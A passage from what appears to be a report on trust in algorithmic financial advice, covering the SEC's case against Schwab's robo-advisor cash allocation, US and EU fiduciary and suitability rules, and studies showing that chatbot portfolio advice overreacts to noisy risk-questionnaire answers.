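The effect of losses is the least clear. Participants in the admissions experiment were less willing to use the model after seeing it err, and seeing interim results weakened the preference for ChatGPT, but young adults in the fund-manager experiment did not penalize the algorithm more than the human for bad results. The form of the feedback may explain the difference, since a forecast that misses by 20 percentiles is plainly an error, while a portfolio that falls by 20% may have been a good choice. Laboratory evidence on errors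 is therefore of limited use for predicting how clients react to a market crash. In a crash, Vanguard's clients were more likely to leave if they had a low-retention adviser, and French savers approved fewer of the recommended trades.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output probably makes them more willing to accept it in finance too, though Dietvorst and colleagues tested this on forecasts of test scores. Moral content is the least supported explanation, because it changed people's choices in one experiment but not in the next.

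### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when the adviser is competent and honest enough to deserve it. Warranted trust should also respond to evidence, so that it falls when the advice gets worse. An experiment can measure this by giving people both good and bad advice and calculating

discrimination = share of good advice followed − share of bad advice followed

A person who follows 80% of good advice and 20% of bad advice scores 60 points, while one who follows 80% of both scores zero. The two would look equally trusting in an experiment that gave only good advice.

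Most of the studies measure how much people follow advice and do little or nothing to test whether they can recognize bad advice. Logg and colleagues calculate the weight people give to advice from how far they move toward it, regardless of whether it is right. The robo-advisor in Filiz and colleagues' experiment was always right, so the only mistake they could count was rejecting good advice. In the admissions experiment, the model was better on average, and choosing one's own forecasts was also a mistake for most people. These experiments can't identify people who would follow an algorithm however bad its advice was.

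In the savings-bank experiment, the bankers and the AI were each right on seven loans and wrong on three, so the material for the test existed. But the main result counts every decision that matched the recommendation, right or wrong. The following calculation shows why that matters. It uses the 79% and 68% from the loans with identical advice, and assumes that customers were equally likely to follow a recommendation whether or not it was right:

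| Correct decisions out of ten | AI alone (68% followed) | Banker involved (79% followed) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right on 7 loans | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Advice right on 3 loans | 4.3 | 3.8 |

With a banker involved, customers made on average 0.5 more correct decisions out of ten when the advice was good and 0.5 fewer when it was bad. The gain Yang and colleagues found is real, but it came from the quality of the recommendations. The banker's presence did not help customers judge that quality.

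Kapadia and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that trust can vary for no good reason, because they kept the recommendation the same but people's opinions still changed. Financial knowledge didn't protect people from this. The link between how knowledgeable a source seemed and how much participants trusted it was slightly stronger among those who scored higher on a short financial literacy test. The experiment with fund managers comes closest to testing judgment, since participants had to work out from the returns which manager was better, and luck misled many of them.

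People can't rely on experience to correct misplaced trust in financial advice. In the admissions experiment, participants who did the practice rounds saw the actual outcome after each forecast, but Ruth may wait decades to learn whether her portfolio was a good choice. She can see right away whether the advice reads well, whether she can change it, and whether a person stands behind it. Each of these features made people more willing to accept advice in at least one of the experiments, and a firm can supply all of them without improving the advice.

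The experiments also leave out advisers with a motive to mislead. Yang and colleagues paid their bankers for accurate recommendations, and the professionals in the Swedish experiment either shared the client's result or got a flat sum. Participants there knew about the difference in pay only because Holzmeister and colleagues told them. To test whether clients can protect themselves, researchers would have to give some participants an adviser that earns more from a worse recommendation and see whether those participants follow it less.

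## Schwab Intelligent Portfolios: a conflict of interest inside the algorithm

Unlike the advisers in the experiments, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios made more money for its owner when it gave worse recommendations. Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokerages, launched this robo-advisor in March 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fee. As at Wealthfront, clients answered a questionnaire, accepted a portfolio and left the software to rebalance it. But every portfolio also held a good deal of cash, on which Schwab made money. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered three Schwab companies to pay $187 million for misleading clients about this.

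### How a free service made money

Schwab moved clients' cash into its affiliate, Charles Schwab Bank, which lent the money at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference. *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (Bergen, Bednar and Shamailova, 2022), a summary of the SEC's order for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports that Schwab's managers decided to hold an average of 12.5% of clients' money in cash so that they would not need to charge an advisory fee. The most aggressive portfolio held 6% in cash and the most conservative 29.4%.

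The managers set these percentages before the software built the portfolios. Schwab in effect added a condition to the kind of problem that Wealthfront's formula solves:

cash share = c

Here c is a percentage chosen to earn the bank a minimum amount of revenue. Adding this condition can never raise the best return available at a given level of risk, and it usually lowers that return if the software would otherwise have picked a different amount of cash. Even if the rest of the calculation were flawless, the client's portfolio would still hold an amount of cash chosen to earn the bank revenue.

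Schwab's own data showed that the cash would cause clients to earn less under most market conditions while taking the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's press release on the case, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Bergen and colleagues describe the order more narrowly, saying the cash would lower returns when other assets, such as stocks, did better than cash. Such assets normally beat cash over decades, but not every year. In 2018, US stocks lost about 4%, while short-term government debt earned nearly 2%.

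### What the cash cost on a $100,000 account

The SEC found that the cash lowered clients' returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have, but the order doesn't give a percentage. A rough yearly figure is

cost = balance × share in cash × (return on what the cash displaced − interest on the cash)

Suppose the cash pays 1%, bonds return 3% and stocks return 6%, so the gap is 2 points for bonds and 5 points for stocks. On a $100,000 account:

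| Portfolio | Cash held | Yearly cost if it displaced bonds | Yearly cost if it displaced stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | $6,000 | $120 | $300 |
| Average | $12,500 | $250 | $625 |
| Most conservative | $29,400 | $588 | $1,470 |

Wealthfront's 0.25% fee would be $250 on any of these accounts, the same as the average Schwab client's cost if the cash replaced bonds. RIABiz, a trade publication, estimated the hidden charge at about 0.30% a year and reported that some experts thought it could reach 0.75%.

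The stock column overstates the harm, because a client with more stocks would also have taken more risk. In a year when stocks fell by 20%, the average client would have lost $2,625 more if her cash had been in stocks.

Unlike an ordinary percentage fee, the charge also varied with the client's attitude to risk. A cautious client probably gave up bonds, at a cost of $588, and a bold one probably gave up stocks, at a cost of $300. On these assumptions, someone who answered the questionnaire cautiously paid about twice as much for the same software.

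Charles Schwab defended the design in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022). The company called cash a key component of any sound investment strategy and said it was proud to let investors avoid the advisory fee in return for holding some of their money in cash. That could be a fair bargain for some people, provided they know its terms.

### What Schwab told its clients

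Registered advisers in the US must give clients a brochure, part of a standard filing called Form ADV, that describes their services, fees and conflicts of interest. In a brochure from before the launch, Schwab was fairly candid. It disclosed that the service held more cash than its rivals because clients paid no advisory fee. It also disclosed that it had a conflict of interest in setting the cash level, and that this conflict would lead to more cash and could hurt performance in a rising market. After the press criticized the service in late February 2015, Schwab rewrote the brochure and took out details of the conflict.

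Bergen and colleagues go through the statements that replaced them:

| What Schwab told clients | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| A "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the cash level | Managers set the level first, to meet revenue targets for the bank |
| The cash "can affect" risk and performance | Schwab's analyses showed that it would lower returns whenever other assets beat cash |
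| The bank's earnings created a "potential conflict of interest", which sound portfolio theory mitigated | The conflict was actual, and the preset cash kept the portfolios from reaching the best return |
| The service had no hidden fees | The cash cost clients about as much as a fee |

Schwab agreed to give up the $45.9 million it had made on the cash between March 2015 and November 2018, plus $5.6 million in interest, and to pay a $135 million penalty. The money was to go to the affected clients. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures and marketing, and to adopt the recommendations. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. In its statement, Schwab pointed out that the order acknowledged it had addressed these matters years earlier.

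Clients had tried to sue on their own. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) reports that their class action concerned up to $500 million in missed gains. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that the suit alleged a breach of fiduciary duty and that a federal judge in California dismissed it six days before the SEC announced its settlement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the federal law on investment advisers lets clients sue to cancel an advisory contract but not to recover damages for a breach. To recover such losses, clients depend on state law, on arbitration if they signed an agreement like Ruth's, or on the regulator.

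### Loyalty, care and consent

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes an adviser a fiduciary but doesn't spell out what that involves. In 1963 the Supreme Court wrote that the Act was meant to "eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias an adviser, even unconsciously. The fullest current account of the duty is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which applies to robo-advisors as well as human advisers. It was published after the period covered by the Schwab order, but the SEC wrote that it was reaffirming and clarifying existing duties.

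A draft of the interpretation described the duty of loyalty as putting the client's interest "first". After an industry group objected, the SEC changed the wording to require that an adviser not "subordinate" the client's interest to its own. A firm may therefore profit from its clients in ways that create a conflict, but it must either eliminate the conflict or disclose it fully and fairly and get the client's informed consent.

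To be full and fair, disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. The SEC's example of inadequate disclosure is an adviser telling clients that it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. Schwab's brochure had the same fault when it called its conflict "potential". Wealthfront's disclosure about lending out clients' securities is much better because it names the practice and states the company's share of the income.

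Informed consent is a weaker protection than it sounds. The adviser has to put a client in a position to understand a conflict, but does not have to establish that she understood it. She can consent implicitly, by signing up or remaining a client. However, the adviser cannot rely on her consent if it knows, or should know, that she has misunderstood. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to ordinary clients, the adviser has to remove it or reduce it until it can be explained.

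Under the duty of care, the adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. How closely it must monitor the client's account depends on their arrangement. A firm that charges a yearly percentage for managing a portfolio has an extensive duty to monitor it, but one that sells a single financial plan probably has none. Cost is one of many considerations, so the adviser does not have to recommend the cheapest investment.

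The SEC's complaint was about what Schwab told clients. Bergen and colleagues note that the agency did not call the cash levels themselves wrongful. The case therefore doesn't settle whether putting 29.4% of a cautious saver's money in cash, a level chosen for the bank's benefit, could satisfy the duty of care. Disclosure would not have settled it either, because the SEC's position is that consent to a conflict does not by itself meet the adviser's duty to act in the client's best interest.

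An adviser cannot contract out of its fiduciary duty. The SEC considers a statement that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or a blanket waiver of all conflicts, inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client. It also sees few if any cases in which an adviser may ask an ordinary client to give up claims that the law does not let her waive. A conversational assistant's terms of service often disclaim responsibility for its answers, but an adviser covered by the Act could not use such a disclaimer to avoid its duty.

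### Brokers and retirement advice

Many Americans get recommendations from a broker instead of an adviser. Brokers carry out trades for customers and often earn commissions on them. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in ordinary customers' best interest when recommending investments, without putting their own interests ahead of the customers'. Brokers must disclose important facts about the relationship, take reasonable care over recommendations and have written policies for dealing with conflicts.

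The main difference is that a broker's duty attaches to the recommendation, so it doesn't have to monitor the account after the customer buys unless it has agreed to. An adviser with a continuing relationship has to keep monitoring even if it makes no trades. For one kind of conflict, though, the brokers' rule requires more than disclosure. Firms must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period.

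Workplace retirement plans fall under a separate law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). It prohibits fiduciaries from taking certain kinds of conflicted payment unless an exemption allows it. This is stricter than a duty to disclose, so firms have fought hard over who counts as a fiduciary. A 1975 regulation sets a five-part test. The adviser must make investment recommendations for a fee, do so regularly, have a mutual understanding with the client, expect the advice to be a primary basis for the client's decisions, and fit it to the client's needs.

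The condition that advice be regular leaves a large gap. A worker who changes jobs with $80,000 in her old employer's plan might ask someone once whether to move it into an individual retirement account. This may be the largest financial decision she has ever made, and the person she asks may earn a commission if she moves the money. But because she asks only once, the advice does not count as regular.

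The Labor Department tried to close this gap with a 2024 rule, its third attempt since 2010 to redefine who is a fiduciary. Two federal courts in Texas blocked the rule that July, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2026. The Department of Labor (2026) then restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans for a new rule. It agreed with the rule's opponents that the 2024 version had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust and confidence with the saver.

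Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026) explains that the Labor Department also withdrew its 2020 position that a first recommendation to move retirement savings could count as the start of regular advice. Brokers and insurers now rely largely on the old five-part test and a 2005 opinion about moving retirement savings, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks*. The best-interest rule for brokers still applies.

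### Tax features that did not work as described

The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisors in December 2018, against Wealthfront and a small New York firm called Hedgeable. It brought a case against Betterment in 2023. Two of the three cases concerned tax-loss harvesting, the practice of selling investments that have fallen in value, using the loss to reduce taxes, and buying something similar. US tax rules postpone the deduction if the investor buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale, which is called a wash sale.

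The SEC (2018) found that Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales but did not do so. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax-loss harvesting strategy. Wealthfront also reposted clients' praise on Twitter, which the rules then prohibited, and paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosure. It paid a $250,000 penalty, or about three days' income at a fee of 0.25% on the $11 billion it then managed.

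Hedgeable published comparisons between its clients' returns and those of two competitors. The comparisons included less than 4% of Hedgeable's accounts, which had done better than average, and the competitors' figures did not come from their actual trading models. Hedgeable paid an $80,000 penalty.

Betterment's failures from 2016 to 2019 were more varied. It changed how often its software scanned accounts for losses and did not tell clients. It also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting losses for others. The SEC (2023) counted more than 25,000 affected accounts and about $4 million in lost tax benefits, an average of at most about $160 an account. Betterment paid $9 million to be distributed to clients. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested.

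Wealthfront and Betterment, like Schwab and Hedgeable, settled without admitting or denying the findings. All four cases were based mainly on differences between what a firm told people and what it did. None tested whether the software had recommended suitable portfolios, which is harder to prove.

Finding several of these failures required access to the firms' records. An SEC examination led to the Betterment investigation, and examinations contributed to the Schwab investigation. A Betterment client whose account missed a $160 tax benefit had no practical way to notice, because her statement would not show a trade that was never made.

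### Whether software can be a fiduciary

Early critics argued that a robo-advisor could not be a fiduciary. The Massachusetts Securities Division, which oversees smaller advisers in that state, warned in April 2016 that fully automated services might be inherently unable to carry out the duty. It objected that they did not meet their clients or investigate their circumstances in any depth, that they barely personalized their advice, and that some declined in their contracts to act in the client's best interest. This criticism has some force, because a human adviser who met Ruth might notice if she seemed frightened by an answer she had just given.

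The SEC's staff published guidance on robo-advisors in February 2017. Stone, in *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*, reads it as an answer to critics who doubted that these services could meet fiduciary standards. The staff reasoned that robo-advisors are registered advisers and owe the same duties as any other. Anderson, Burns and colleagues (2017), in *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers*, add that robo-advisors should tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts.

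The staff suggested that firms also explain what the algorithm assumes, when employees might override it, and what direct and indirect costs clients bear. Schwab's cash was an indirect cost, and the firm kept misdescribing it for well over a year after the guidance. Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) sets out another suggestion, that firms disclose any conflicts of an outside company that helped develop the algorithm. The staff also suggested that firms test their code before and after deploying it, and tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. Betterment's failures were largely in these areas.

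On this view, the duty falls on the firm, and the software is only its means of giving advice. The SEC's 2019 interpretation addresses the complaint about narrow questionnaires in a similar way. An adviser's duty depends on the job it has agreed to do, so a firm that manages one portfolio does not have to plan all of the client's finances, provided it makes the limits clear.

To prove a violation of the provision it used against two of the Schwab companies, the SEC needs to show only negligence, not intent to deceive. The 1963 ruling also covers unconscious bias, which fits a program that reflects its maker's preferences but has none of its own.

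In a 2017 *Columbia Law Review* note, *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, Megan Ji argued that critics were wrong to focus on the duty of care, which an algorithm could meet. She thought regulators should look harder at the duty of loyalty, because a firm can program its existing conflicts of interest into the algorithm. Schwab had been programming its own conflicts into its algorithm since 2015.

Even when the firm is responsible for a breach, someone still has to find it. At Schwab, managers chose the cash percentages, so the SEC could look in the company's records for the decision and the reasons for it. If a company instead trained a model partly on the revenue from its recommendations, and the model learned to favor cash, nobody would have chosen a percentage. An investigator would have to show the bias from a large sample of the model's advice. The same problem would arise with a conversational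 assistant that came to favor its advertisers. The company could still be liable under a negligence standard if a careful company would have tested for the bias.

### Whether disclosure protects clients

Schwab changed the candid brochure before the launch, so its clients never had a chance to react to it. The press did react. Disclosure often works this way because most clients don't read the document, but a journalist or competitor might. The firm then has to defend what it wrote. Disclosure also gives the regulator a written statement to check against the firm's records. Without such statements, the SEC would have had a much weaker case against Schwab, and perhaps no case against Wealthfront over wash sales.

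Disclosure does much less to protect the individual client. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, people discounted their advice, but not by enough, and the advisers exaggerated more than those whose conflict was kept secret. People who were told of the conflict earned less than those who were not.

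Only part of this applies to a robo-advisor. Issuing a warning doesn't make software feel entitled to exaggerate, although it might make the managers who set its limits feel that way. But clients would have the same trouble working out how far to discount the advice. To adjust for Schwab's conflict, a client would have needed to know how much cash the software would have held if the conflict hadn't existed, and only Schwab could easily calculate that.

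Disclosure may also work better on a screen than in person. In a 2013 study, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, as a robo-advisor's clients can.

Full delegation weakens consent, because the client agrees once, at sign-up, and afterward consents by doing nothing. D'Acunto and Rossi found that most investors don't know what they pay in explicit fees, and a charge taken as a slightly lower return is even harder to see.

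In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to interact with investors. A firm would have had to check whether its use of the technology put its own interest ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The proposal defined the technology broadly, as any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investment behavior. The SEC argued that such systems could spread a conflict to many investors at once, and that investors might not be able to understand an explanation of how the systems worked.

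Schwab's preset cash allocation would probably have failed this test no matter how clearly the company described it. Schwab could have complied by letting the software choose the cash level without regard to the bank's income, or by charging an ordinary fee.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, and the industry strongly opposed it. Critics pointed out that the definition could cover a spreadsheet, and that firms might give up useful tools because they could not afford to check every one for conflicts. They also objected to abandoning the long-standing principle that an informed client may accept a conflict. The worry about breadth was well founded, but it is less clear that clients could realistically be informed in the cases the SEC had in mind.

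In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal along with 13 others and said it did not intend to issue final rules on them. Advisers remain under the 2019 interpretation, which requires a firm to reduce a conflict only when the firm cannot explain it well enough for clients to consent. Schwab's conflict was easy to explain. By June 2022, Schwab was telling clients in its standard disclosures that it earned income from their cash, and that the cash lowered performance when riskier assets did better.

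## The risk questionnaire: suitability rules and how chatbots apply them

Schwab assigned each client a portfolio based on her answers to the questionnaire, though its managers decided how much cash each portfolio held. Her answers carry this much weight because of the suitability rule, which an adviser can follow only if the answers are accurate. But many people answer the question about risk differently when asked again.

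### What an adviser has to find out

In the United States, the best-known version of the rule is *2111. Suitability*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers. It requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must make a reasonable effort to obtain and analyze nine pieces of information about the customer: age, tax status, financial situation, other investments, past experience, goals, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The broker can leave one out only if it records a specific reason why that item is irrelevant.

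The rule has three parts. A recommendation must suit at least some investors, it must suit the particular customer, and a series of trades must not be excessive even if each trade looks fine by itself. A fund that bets on oil prices might suit some investors but not Ruth. The broker must also have reason to believe that the customer can afford the commitment, and can't disclaim any of these responsibilities.

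The best-interest rule for brokers has since replaced Rule 2111 for ordinary customers, but it keeps the same list of facts. Robo-advisors such as Wealthfront must give suitable advice as part of their duty of care. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff also suggested that robo-advisors check whether their questions gather enough information, whether clients will understand the questions, and what happens when answers conflict, according to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers*.

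MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms to learn about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. The financial situation includes capacity for loss, meaning how much the client could lose and still meet her commitments. The objectives include her willingness to take risk, which may be much higher or lower than her capacity for loss. A retiree, for example, may be willing to risk money he can't spare.

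The EU markets regulator's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (ESMA, 2023) define robo-advice as advice or portfolio management that reaches clients through an automated or semi-automated system, so the definition would cover an investment firm's chatbot as well as its web form. Under the guidelines, firms should tell clients how much people are involved and how to reach one, whether the questionnaire is the only source of information about them, and when the firm will update that information.

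ESMA puts the responsibility for suitability on the firm. A firm shouldn't ask a client to confirm that an investment suits her, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce its responsibility to her. It should also avoid relying on her self-assessment, for example by asking how large a loss she would accept over a given period instead of whether she feels comfortable with risk.

When a client's answers contradict each other, such as when she reports little experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, ESMA expects the firm to contact her and resolve the contradiction. Software can do some of this by pointing out the conflict on screen and inviting her to reconsider. Wealthfront lowers the client's score when her answers conflict, which is cautious, but it doesn't ask her which answer she meant.

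### The same client at different firms

Neither regulator prescribes the questions or the formula that turns answers into a portfolio. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a 2018 study by Michael Tertilt and Peter Scholz found that robo-advisors map short questionnaires to portfolios in very different ways.

One reason is that firms ask about different things. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, summarize a seven-question form that Schwab publishes for investors. Two questions cover how long the client will invest and how quickly she will then spend the money. The other five cover her knowledge of investing, how much risk she would take compared with other people, which investments she has owned, what she would do after a loss, and which range of outcomes she prefers. None covers her income, savings or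 debts, whereas Wealthfront estimates Ruth's capacity for risk from her age and income.

If Ruth has only ever had a savings account, Schwab's questions about knowledge and past investments will lower her score, while Wealthfront's projection of her retirement finances might raise it. Schwab could therefore give her a conservative portfolio and Wealthfront an aggressive one. Schwab also asks how willing she is to take risks compared with other people, which is close to the self-assessment that ESMA advises against. Its question about how she would react to a loss is closer to what ESMA recommends.

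Human advisers tend to make the opposite mistake. Research that Bakshi and colleagues cite found that they often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

### How often people change their answer

In its Survey of Consumer Finances, the US Federal Reserve asked a group of households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take when they saved or invested. The four possible answers ranged from substantial risk for substantial returns to no risk at all. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, Bakshi and colleagues found that 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more.

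The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank from most timid to boldest, and 0 would mean that the 2007 answers didn't help predict the 2009 ones.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and must have changed some people's minds. But the average answer barely moved, so the crisis didn't simply make everybody more timid. In a smaller study in Basel and Berlin, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. 36% of them changed their rating by two points or more, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.57. People may answer differently because of their mood, the way they read the question, or something in that morning's news.

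### Seven chatbots and one changed answer

Bakshi and colleagues then tested how these changes affect advice. They described each of 800 survey households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets, to seven AI models. The description gave the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, along with their 2007 answer to the risk question. The researchers asked each model for the percentage of the person's financial assets to hold in stocks, then repeated the test with only the risk answer changed to the one from 2009.

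AI models can also give different replies to identical prompts. To measure this, the researchers sent every prompt twice for 200 of the households. The figures below are average changes in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points:

| Model | Risk answer changed | Same prompt twice | Per level of the risk answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
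| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

When a person's answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points, even though all the other facts were the same. Across all 800 households, most of which had repeated their answer, it moved by 10 to 16 points on average. The models' own randomness was small by comparison. An assistant may word its reply differently each time, but in this test it recommended nearly the same percentage.

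The researchers also tested other wordings on 100 households, including one that told the models they were fiduciaries who had to act in the client's best interest. This wording did not make the models' advice steadier. The average change was 13 to 19 points, compared with 12 to 18 for the same households under the original wording.

The researchers described each of another 100 households once for every rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended that every household hold no stocks, whatever its age or wealth.

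The advice was least stable for people under 40, moving by an average of 20 points, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often. The models also moved their advice further for each change in a younger person's answers, because they limit how much older clients hold in stocks. At a rating of 10, they advised clients under 40 to hold 85% in stocks and those aged 60 and over to hold 55%. The advice also moved more for poorer households, mostly because they were younger.

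Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not financial outcomes. Unstable advice may still be better than none. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated people following a chatbot's advice throughout their lives and found that it moved them closer to what economic theory recommends.

### How far the advice ought to move

Some movement is right. If Ruth really has become bolder, she should probably hold more stocks. Classical test theory, which psychologists use to allow for errors in tests, offers a way to work out how much more. It treats an answer as the sum of two parts:

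answer = attitude + noise

The calculation starts with the share of variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude. If attitudes held steady between the two interviews, this share equals the retest correlation, 0.47, and the remaining 0.53 is noise.

An adviser who knew age, income and the other facts in the description could have predicted 21% of the variation in answers without asking the questions. Noise is assumed to be unrelated to these facts, so all of that 21% is real variation.

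An answer is useful for what it adds to the facts. With the predictable part removed, 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 of the variation is left, and 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of that is real. The adviser should therefore give the surprising part of an answer a weight of

(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 ÷ 0.79 = 0.33

and estimate the client's attitude as

predicted attitude + 0.33 × (answer − predicted attitude)

Suppose the levels run from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk, and that people of Ruth's age and means typically answer 2. If she answers 3, the estimate of her attitude is 2.33. If she answers 2 the next time, the estimate falls to 2, a drop of a third of a level when her answer dropped by a whole level.

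GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommended stock share by 26.7 percentage points for each level of the answer. With the weight applied, the change would be 0.33 × 26.7 = 8.8 points. On Ruth's $10,000, that would move about $880 into or out of stocks instead of $2,670.

This correction assumes that the model would move its advice by 26.7 points for a true one-level change in attitude, which nobody can check directly. If the model already makes some allowance for noise, multiplying by 0.33 allows for it twice. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this by telling the models that answers to the question were very reliable, which should have made any model that had been discounting the answers follow them more closely. Five of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, barely changed. Before the line was added, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the answer 89% as much weight as it did afterward, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave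 it 77% as much. The two Claude models therefore seem to discount the answer, but by much less than the theory recommends. The test is only suggestive, because a model could have ignored the added line.

The correction also depends on how much of the change between interviews was noise. If people had real reasons to change their minds, the answers are more reliable than 0.47 implies, and advice should follow them more closely. The effect on GPT-6.1 Sol would be as follows:

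| Reliability of the answer | Weight | Points of stock per level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (US survey) | 0.33 | 8.8 |
| 0.57 (Basel and Berlin) | 0.46 | 12.2 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 15.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 19.9 |
| No correction | 1.00 | 26.7 |

At a reliability of 0.47, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the correction would allow. Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question with a reliability as high as 0.80, but even at that level six of the models moved their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they should have. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the right amount. The finding that models overreact is therefore fairly robust, though the size of the overreaction is uncertain.

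The correction consistently applies each model's own standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. None of this establishes how much stock anyone should hold.

### Leaning on a single fact

A model can rely too heavily on one answer even if that answer is accurate. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) call this heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, family, goals and attitude to risk varied more or less independently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three versions of the newer GPT-5.4 each built portfolios for these clients from the same 20 products.

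Ross and Lo then trained simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and calculated what share of the predictive power came from each one. For the amount in stocks, attitude to risk provided 88% of it with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 55% with GPT-5.4. To summarize the concentration, they squared the shares and added them up:

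concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The total is 1 if one characteristic decides everything and 0.1 if ten matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, nearly all of it from attitude to risk (0.88² = 0.77).

The newer models spread weight across more factors. Requiring the models to search the web cut GPT-4o's reliance on attitude to risk when it chose how much cash to hold, from 82% to 42%. But it raised GPT-5.4 Mini's reliance on it for stocks from 54% to 63%, and it made all three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios vary less from client to client.

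Ross and Lo conclude that current models are probably not suitable advisers. Weighing attitude to risk heavily does not in itself breach suitability rules, since FINRA accepts that the importance of each fact varies from case to case, and portfolio theory also makes attitude to risk central. Their better argument is about capacity for loss. Income contributed very little to the models' choices, and debt was not the leading factor for any type of asset, so a client with large debts who described herself as aggressive would probably have gotten an aggressive portfolio.

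*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, offers similar evidence. It gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries and found that they failed to consider a household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it. This weakens one of the advantages that a conversational assistant seemed to have over a robo-advisor. Ruth can mention her $6,000 of credit-card debt, and the assistant may discuss it sensibly, but the debt may not affect the recommended portfolio.

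*From Humans to Algorithms* (2026), by the economists Matthias Rumpf, Michael Haliassos, Tetyana Kosyakova and Thomas Otter, compared one AI model with professional and lay advisers. Bakshi and colleagues report that the model's advice responded about three times as strongly as the human advisers' to the client's stated attitude to risk.

The human figure is an imperfect benchmark, though. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) described randomly assigned investors to professionals and lay people and asked how much each investor should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investor's circumstances broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their advice. A human adviser may follow a client's answer less closely partly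 because his own tastes affect his advice.

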